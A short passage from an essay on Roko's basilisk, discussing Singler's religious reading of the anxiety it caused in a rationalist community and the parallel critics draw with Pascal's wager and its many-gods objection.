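Singler's reading helps explain why the idea caused such anxiety in a community that prided itself on reason, though it fits the few members who took the threat seriously better than the majority, who rejected it. The likeness to religion doesn't make the argument false, but it does let critics of the basilisk borrow from the long debate about Pascal's wager, in which the objection that there are many possible gods was already familiar.
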